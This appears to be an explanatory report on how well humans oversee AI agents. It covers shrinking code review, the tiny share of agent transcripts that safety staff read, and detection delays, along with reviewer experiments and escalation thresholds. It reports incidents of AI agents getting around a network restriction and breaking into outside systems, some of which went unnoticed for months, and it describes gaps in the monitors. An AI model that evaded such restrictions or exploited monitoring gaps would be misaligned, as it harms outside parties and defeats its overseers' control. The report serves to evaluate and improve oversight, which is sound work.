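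The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

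Reviewers didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to have a human reviewer and received 9 percent more human comments. They also took 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance. There was less review per pull request overall because there were more pull requests of every kind. Late in the study, the company began letting an AI tool approve some pull requests without a human reviewer.

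### What flat merge and revert rates can't show

Two common signs of quality hardly changed at the company. Developers still merged most of their pull requests, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the week or two after an AI-written change. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary.

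The merge rate depends on the review process. If reviewers become less strict, they accept more bad code, and the merge rate stays the same or goes up.

The revert rate is more informative because it reflects problems that someone found later, but it misses those nobody has found. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet leads to no reversal, and neither does working code that will be hard to change next year. Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. And the rate can stay flat while the number of reversals rises. If 20 of 1,000 changes are reversals and later 62 of 3,100 are, the rate is 2 percent both times, but the company has undone about three times as many mistakes.

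The flat rates have at least three possible explanations: the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, the human reviews had never caught much, or nobody had yet found the extra defects. To find out, the company could have planted known defects, or given a random sample of pull requests a careful human review and compared the defects that later appeared in them with those in the rest.

The company gave its staff AI tools without a spending limit and had many new projects, so its output probably grew more than most firms' would. But its loss of human review may not be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines over time, both on pull requests written with AI and on those written without it. Among contributors the study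 classes as operators of agent fleets, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Part of that decline came from changes in the mix of projects, since the share fell only to about 40 percent among projects that stayed active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Many of these may be small changes by people working on their own projects, who have no colleague to ask.

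*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Pull requests from all five agents it studied were merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five received more comments than human ones, which the study interprets as a sign that reviewers engaged more actively. However, comments are an imperfect measure of human attention, since review bots wrote about half of them at the company He and colleagues studied.

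### How much AI companies read

Companies that build AI models use large numbers of agents themselves. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research. Even if OpenAI's researchers did nothing but watch agents in real time, each would have 5.7 workdays of activity to watch every workday.

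Pistillo and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that safety staff read less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside these companies. For Anthropic, they worked the figure out from two of the company's own publications, a risk report from August and an article on measuring the pace of AI development. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. A transcript is the record of one agent's run. Staff read about 50 a week. The rest is arithmetic:

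- If monitors flag two transcripts in 1,000, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.002, or 50 million a week. Staff read 50 of those, or 0.0001 percent.
- If monitors flag one in 1,000, the total is 100,000 ÷ 0.001, or 100 million a week. Staff read 0.00005 percent.

Staff therefore read one transcript in every one or two million, and one in every 2,000 that the monitors flag. A rud.is commentary (2026) on the August report also gives a figure of about 50 a week, and explains that another automated stage filters out false alarms before researchers see anything.

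The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and counts only dedicated safety review. Engineers also see some of the same activity when they read code or use an agent's results, so the share of the agents' work that no person sees is smaller than 99.9999 percent.

For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues give a range of 0.001 to 0.01 percent of runs by its internal coding agents, or between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. They attribute this to a March 2026 OpenAI article on how the company monitors those agents, but they don't show their calculation. The figure is the share of runs escalated for review, which may differ from the share that staff read. These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the two companies.

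Reviewing a tiny share can be enough if nearly all the activity is harmless and the monitors pick the right 50 transcripts. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they do. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its automated summaries or of the human review that follows them, and OpenAI listed standards for the reliability of its human reviewers as future work. Staff also can't learn from those 50 transcripts how much the monitors miss, because the monitors selected them. They could learn this from a random sample, but to have a good chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts, they would need to check 3,000, which would take 60 weeks at 50 a week.

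Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reading 50 a week would take nearly two years. This assumes staff could read no more than 50 a week, but that may only be the number the filters usually pass on. In an emergency a company could assign more people, though they might be unfamiliar with the work.

Review also slows agents down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. This delay is much easier to see than the harm an approval might have prevented, which gives companies an incentive to remove approvals whether or not they have tested what will replace them.

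### How long staff take to notice

Even when a monitor flags the right transcript, an agent can keep acting until someone stops it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. According to the company's account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, its monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the review began, so faster ways to judge the alarm and stop the run would have helped more than a faster alarm.

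Other reviews start much later. Anthropic reported in August that staff almost always review a flagged transcript within a week of the agent's run, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough for staff to learn about a recurring problem but far too late to prevent a particular action.

The delays are even longer when no alarm reaches the right people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's August coverage, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was about a week after the attack ended.

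Anthropic took longer to find similar incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident it had disclosed by then took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The models were supposed to attempt simulated break-ins during these tests, so a monitor would have had to distinguish those from real ones.

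The search covered about 141,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken one person nearly six years of full-time work. Anthropic had an AI agent do the search because of this volume and because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

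## Whether better design makes reviewers more accurate

So far, experiments have found clearer ways to present an agent's work but little sign that these help people catch more errors. Reviewers may miss errors because the screen hides the evidence and the job leaves them no time to look for it, or they may be unable to stay alert for rare mistakes, whatever screen they have. A company can fix a bad screen, but if attention is the problem, it has to change how much it asks of reviewers.

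### Three studies of an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent whose users can edit its plan, approve its actions and read a record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked the results using its standard record, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a food order and believed it,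 but the basket contained two.

The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A "specification" display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. One such assumption was that a family buying a museum membership didn't want guest passes. Participants then judged whether the agent's finished answers were right.

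| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but the first column represents only about 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier.

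Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows a sensible series of steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly. In the kettle case, "find order, confirm damage, refund customer" would look fine, but a note that the agent "assumed the customer meant the more recent of two orders" would show the employee where to look.

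In the third study, the researchers compared the standard display with a new one that linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard record | New display | Hedges' g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
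| Time taken when the participant found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. Participants who found an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the difference is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The minus sign means they took less time. The accuracy figure of 0.18 means two more correct judgements out of 48.

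Those two extra correct judgments came from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display.

The increase in confidence is more worrying. With the standard record, participants were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6 out of 7) than when they accepted a right one (5.0). A company could have used that doubt to choose which approvals to recheck. With the new display, confidence was about the same for wrong answers (4.8) and right ones (4.7), so it would no longer help a company choose.

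The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the annotations by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. Reviewers therefore saw green ticks beside some of the agent's mistakes. A display based on the agent's own account can be easier to read without helping reviewers notice errors.

A study of 12 people is too small to settle whether the display works, though it can show how reviewers go wrong. The range for accuracy includes both moderate harm and a large benefit, and only the range for confidence excludes zero, narrowly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54 to 64 percent, a study would need about 375 wrong answers per display instead of 24. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between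 the displays.

How reviewers use the evidence also matters. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks rather than tests that could have exposed those specific defects.

### Fewer and larger decisions

A reviewer who makes five decisions a day can think about each one, but an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said there was no way to go through all the permission requests. In the same paper, 47.7 percent of surveyed software practitioners believed that they read these requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. They tested a design that let them approve a type of action within set limits, such as emails to one company's addresses. Participants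 chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this design as with ordinary prompts. Limited permissions are better than unlimited ones, but this result doesn't show that participants caught more errors.

The best-known evidence for giving reviewers larger decisions comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they may also have more to object to. Suppose a user rejects 60 percent of the proposals they would object to after careful thought, and 2 percent of the rest. That user would reject 3 percent of permission requests if 1.7 percent were objectionable, and 39 percent of plans if 64 percent were. Users could therefore read both equally carefully and still reject them at these different rates. The 64 percent figure is less surprising if it includes safe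 plans that the user didn't want. Planting the same errors in plans and in single requests would show which explanation is right.

An agent's plan can also mislead reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a high-level view of the process can hide errors in how the agent carried out individual steps. They also cite an earlier study in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

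*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly tested whether fewer approval requests help reviewers. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

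| | Every action | Actions a model flagged | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Reducing the approval requests from 18 to 10 didn't help, even though it raised the share that were for actions the user hadn't asked for from 39 to 70 percent. This is evidence against the idea that people review better once a checker removes the routine cases. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so nobody had time to tire, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. Of those who decided on every action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

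The group with rules did worst because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's experiment doesn't establish that. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for this group, which weakens the comparison with the others. The "never" rules did block 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice them.

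### Ranking by harm and reversibility

If reviewers' attention is limited, it makes sense to spend it on actions with serious or permanent consequences. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents used in drug development by how independently they act, whether people can reverse the result and see how it happened, and how it could affect patients. The ranking covers what an agent could do with its tools and passwords if its controls failed, as well as what it is supposed to do. By that standard, a refund agent that can also change customers' bank details is high-risk. The researchers developed the ranking from published documents and 18 interviews with experts and applied it to four kinds of work, but they didn't measure whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

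A ranking also has to place actions correctly. Yan built a separate program that sorts an agent's tools by consequences. When a simulated rule banned one type of action, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools of that type. Some risks depend on facts that aren't in the request. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players approve or refuse commands. Players disagreed about a command that reads a settings file, because the file is harmless on some computers and contains secret keys on others. A blog's game is weak evidence about how often professionals miss threats, but this example shows why such a command can't have one fixed rank.

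### Making the reviewer judge first

People agree with a machine more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, which is called anchoring. The remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has entered theirs. In the shop, the employee would see the customer's message and both kettle orders, then enter which order the customer meant and how much the shop owes. The software would compare this with the agent's proposal and hold the refund if the two differed, so the employee wouldn't have to notice the agent's mistake. But the employee would have to redo most of the agent's job, which is worthwhile for a £600 coffee machine but probably not for every kettle.

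Judging first is one of several designs, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they can continue. These designs began in fields such as medicine and aviation, and researchers have since tested some of them with AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). In that experiment, making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. The designs that worked best often frustrated people.

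Ghosh and colleagues then tried the idea on plans. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI system that gave them a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and a second answered questions about what would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both kinds was no improvement and may have made things worse.

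Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its staff would have picked the wrong one. The experiment is fairly close to reviewing an agent, since people were judging a plan, but the plans were for pieces of writing rather than payments or deletions. It also suggests that Microsoft's display could prompt the reviewer to find one of the agent's assumptions instead of listing them.

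### Planted errors, second reviewers and rotation

Planted errors can improve reviewers' accuracy as well as test it. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, projects images of fake weapons onto its officers' live X-ray screens and measures how often they notice them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. American clinical laboratories must also analyse samples whose results the regulator already knows, or face sanctions.

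Planting errors makes them less rare, and telling reviewers what they missed gives them a chance to learn. If the shop's agent gets only five of 1,000 refunds wrong, adding 20 planted errors raises the share of bad refunds from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from the laboratory experiments that gave people bursts of common targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands planted one error per person, so it measured how often people miss errors but not whether feedback helps.

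A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch 56 percent, because both miss only 44 percent (two-thirds of two-thirds). They also stop nearly twice as many good refunds as one reviewer would, and cost twice as much. In practice their mistakes overlap, especially if both use a screen that shows only one of two kettle orders. Pairing people up didn't help in the laboratory, and the second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has already approved. Hiding the first decision and giving the second reviewer the original records would be safer.

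Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue. Both ideas come from jobs such as monitoring machinery. When approvals interrupt other work, limiting reviewers' workload wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

People whose main task is reviewing may gain more from shorter shifts and better screens, but a company would have to measure the gain with its own staff.

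### How to validate a review step

Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a safety control that needs testing as part of the whole workflow. Jarmak adds a check that should come first, which is whether a reviewer's refusal can stop the action. Some systems log the refusal but let the agent continue. The shop should refuse a few test refunds and confirm that none are paid.

Next, the shop needs a set of wrong refunds, preferably copied from real mistakes. They should vary in difficulty, because easy errors make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a coding agent, used two kinds of defect, one that failed the visible checks and one that passed them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. They caught 29 percent of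 ratings that were wrong by two points and 55 percent of those wrong by four. They often signalled disagreement with a rating but left their own rating unchanged, so the shop should count refusals and not expressions of doubt.

The number of planted errors determines how much the result means. If reviewers catch 80 percent of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere in these ranges:

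| Planted errors | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

A hundred planted errors is a reasonable start. With 1,000 refunds a day, the shop could plant five a day for 20 working days, few enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. The payment system must block these refunds even if someone approves them. If the shop has five reviewers, each sees only about 20 planted errors, which is too few to judge anyone individually. To measure false alarms, a senior employee rechecks the real refunds that reviewers refused and counts how many should have been approved.

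If an automated checker screens work before the reviewers see it, the organization should plant errors before the checker runs, to test both. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that get past every layer. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's checkers with planted attacks, but as of November 2026 no company had published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such tests probably overstate reviewers' accuracy somewhat, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

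Managers should set the pass mark before they see the results, based on the harm the shop can accept. If the agent proposes 50 wrong refunds a day and the shop can afford to pay 15 of them, reviewers have to catch at least 70 percent. To be reasonably sure that they do, the whole plausible range for their catch rate should be above 70 percent. Catching 80 of 100 planted errors would pass, but catching 75 would not, because the range would start at about 66 percent. The shop also needs a maximum false alarm rate, perhaps 3 percent, or reviewers could pass by refusing almost everything.

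If reviewers fail the test, the agent should lose some of its authority the same day. For example, it could handle only refunds under £20 while staff decide the rest. Managers can then look at which errors the reviewers missed. If most involve customers with two orders, the screen needs to show both orders, and if most come late in the shift, the shop can shorten shifts. The agent gets its authority back only after reviewers pass a new test with errors they haven't seen, and the shop repeats the test whenever it changes the agent, the screen or the refund policy. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, so passing the refund test wouldn't let the agent start cancelling orders.

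## Whether agents hand over the right cases in time

A shop can test how well its reviewers judge the refunds they see. But when the agent settles routine refunds alone, staff see only the cases it hands over. The outcome then also depends on whether the agent hands over the right cases and how patient the customer still is when an employee takes over.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the agent is right about a case with probability p, a wrong decision costs the shop W, and a staff decision costs L. If the agent acts alone, errors cost (1 − p)W on average. If it escalates, the shop pays L. The agent should therefore escalate when

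(1 − p)W > L, or equivalently p < 1 − L/W

Suppose a wrong kettle refund costs £50, including the time spent sorting it out, and a staff decision costs £5. The agent should then act alone only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 5/50, or 90 percent. At 95 percent, acting alone costs £2.50 on average, which is less than the £5 for asking staff. The threshold rises with the cost of a mistake. At £600, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99 percent likely to be right.

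The formula needs the agent's true chance of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose it estimates a 0.95 chance for a group of cases where it is right 0.80 of the time. It keeps those cases because it expects errors to cost an average of £2.50 per case, when the true average is £10. Over 100 such cases, the shop loses £1,000 on 20 wrong decisions, while staff could have decided all 100 for £500.

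Underconfidence can waste at most £5 on a case, while overconfidence can waste up to £45. For example, an underconfident agent that claims an 80% chance of being right but is right 95% of the time spends £5 on staff to avoid an average loss of £2.50. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a bigger bias raises it more.

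So far, staff have always been right, which the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect. If staff decide a case wrongly with probability h, escalating costs L + hW, and the threshold becomes

p < 1 − h − L/W

With h = 0.08, the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.82. A handoff is worthwhile only if staff are more accurate than the agent by at least L/W, which is ten percentage points here. The overconfident agent also does less damage now, because a case it gets right 80 percent of the time costs £10 if it acts and £9 if staff decide.

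The value of h also varies from case to case. A blurred photograph that confuses the agent may confuse the employee too. If staff get 30 percent of such cases wrong, the threshold for those cases is only 0.60, and the shop would do better to ask the customer for another photograph. The formula also leaves out anything without a price, such as a customer's wish to speak to a person, so the shop has to add a separate rule for that.

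### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits the first version of this rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, a system choosing between two answers should give one only when the probability that it is correct is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, that probability must be above 80 percent. In the shop, c is £5 divided by £50, or 0.1.

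*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which some errors can be worse than others and a system declines whenever its expected loss reaches the penalty for declining. But Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they usually aren't, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did badly when the probability estimates were far off.

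Research on learning to defer accounts for who takes the case next, which Chow's cost of declining does not. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering systems that learn to predict and to defer at the same time, and Madras and colleagues with including a human expert's decisions in the cost. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions together, one that predicts the answer and one that decides whether the system or the expert should give it. In *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the cost of deferring is the expert's error times a weight, plus a fixed amount, the same form as hW + L.

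A shop that used this approach might find that its staff are excellent at courier disputes but poor at spotting forged receipts, and have its agent hand over more of the disputes. The shop would need past cases that record both the employee's decision and the correct answer. Few shops have many such cases, and what they learned from them would go out of date when staff left.

### Eight models and their thresholds

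Without such training, an agent's own judgement determines when it asks for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested that judgement in eight language models, in a paper from April 2026. The models had to predict decisions that people had really made:

- whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a user rated more highly

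After each prediction, the researchers asked the model whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In the main test, the prompt also included how well a simple rule had predicted similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers used 250 scenarios for each condition and fitted a straight line to how often a model escalated at different levels of accuracy. They used the line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

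The last column below shows the ratio of W to L at which each model's threshold would be right, calculated by applying the escalation rule in reverse.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Error cost ÷ staff cost that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
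| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The prompt in this test didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But for a shop with a ratio of ten, GPT-5-nano's threshold would be about right, while GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead with refunds it had a 60 percent chance of getting right. A threshold above 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model escalates most cases even when the stated accuracy is 100 percent.

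Neither a model's maker nor its size predicted its caution well. The two GPT-5 models differ by 38 percentage points, and the smaller one is more cautious, whereas the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one. The straight line is a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, but using a straight line is unlikely to fully explain differences this large.

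In a fifth task, six of the models were asked whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They escalated 68 to 100 percent of these dilemmas, and the stated accuracy made little difference. That seems sensible, but it shows that a model may escalate because of the subject rather than its chance of being right.

### Overconfident, underconfident and both

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the statement about accuracy from the prompt. If a model escalated as often as when the prompt stated 90 percent, they inferred that its implicit estimate of its own accuracy was about 90 percent. This measure is indirect, because removing the statement could change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

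By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident in at least three-quarters of their conditions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most of theirs. Every model averaged between 75 and 80 percent accuracy, but their estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 97 percent for Mixtral 8x7B.

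GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80 percent, close to the actual 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one condition with Wikipedia comments. An organization that checked only the overall figure would think the agent was well calibrated, even while it handed over easy cases of one kind and kept difficult cases of another.

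How confident a model was and how readily it escalated were also separate traits. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were almost always right, yet it escalated most cases. A company therefore has to test both before relying on a model to escalate cases.

### Better prompts and more training

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75 percent likely to be correct. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this rule.

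| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely.

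Even 87.1 percent is a modest score, because the prompt contained the accuracy and the cost ratio, and one line of code could have used them to make every decision correctly. A company would do better to ask the model only for its chance of being right and use code to compare that with the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then followed this rule almost perfectly, including on the film task, which was not in the training, and at cost ratios from 2 to 50.

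But this success depended on the prompt stating the accuracy. Without it, the trained model followed the rule about 84 percent of the time in the two tasks the researchers tried. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters more, it did so only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The model had learned to use a probability but couldn't estimate one, so it made up an accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. The shop's agent would also have to estimate, because the order system doesn't provide the probability that the agent has opened the wrong kettle order.

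### Two agents with the same accuracy

An agent's stated confidence can be useful even when it is inaccurate. If it is always five points too high, the shop can raise the cutoff from 90 to 95 percent. But if the agent reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers, no cutoff can separate them.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra review this causes. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records. One type of question asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence, and the researchers counted any verdict with confidence below a cutoff as escalated to a clinician.

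The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the reviewers' error rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 10 percent. For each agent they chose a cutoff on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The agent passed if they could be statistically confident that R was at least 76 percent.

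| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Chance that a right verdict gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Review needed if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Review needed if reviewers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| Review needed if reviewers are always right | 27.2% | 25.6% |

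The two agents look equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5 to meet the target. Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to its wrong verdicts. On the measure in the third row, guessing would score 50 percent, and the best of the 16 agents scored only 71 percent. More accurate agents didn't score noticeably higher on this measure.

The size of the gap depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and no clinician reviewed any cases in this study. If reviewers were perfect, the gap would nearly disappear, because sending them the wrong cases would only waste time. If they were 80 percent accurate, the gap would grow to 27 points.

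With the cutoffs chosen in the main test, Sonnet 5 would pass if reviewers got at least 67.7 percent of the escalated cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5 percent. Real reviewers might not reach even the lower figure. The published results imply that slightly under half of Sonnet 5's escalated verdicts were correct. A clinician who kept the correct verdicts and fixed a third of the wrong ones, roughly the share of errors caught by the doctors who edited AI drafts, would get about 64 percent right. But a clinician who knew that about half the verdicts in the queue were wrong would probably read them more carefully than those doctors read the drafts.

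The comparison at a single target is also rather noisy. Agents tend to use only a few round numbers for their confidence, so a small change in the cutoff can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax for 33.9 percent. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and none worked as a cutoff, so it met the target only by sending every case to a person.

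### Real customers on Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Unlike the tests above, it involved real customers waiting for answers. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all the workers handled their chats without an AI agent. From August 15, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an agent that dealt with standard problems, while the other 345 carried on as before. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed.

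Only 5.8 percent of the chats were of a type the agent could handle. The supervising workers still handled the rest themselves, usually with about three chats open at once. They could take over from the agent at any time, and monitoring software alerted them to step in when it detected trouble.

| Chats | Average length | Customer rating, out of 5 | Customers who came back within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
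| All | −3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Suitable for the agent | −15% | −0.41 | No clear change |
| Handled only by staff | −2% | +0.09 | No clear change |

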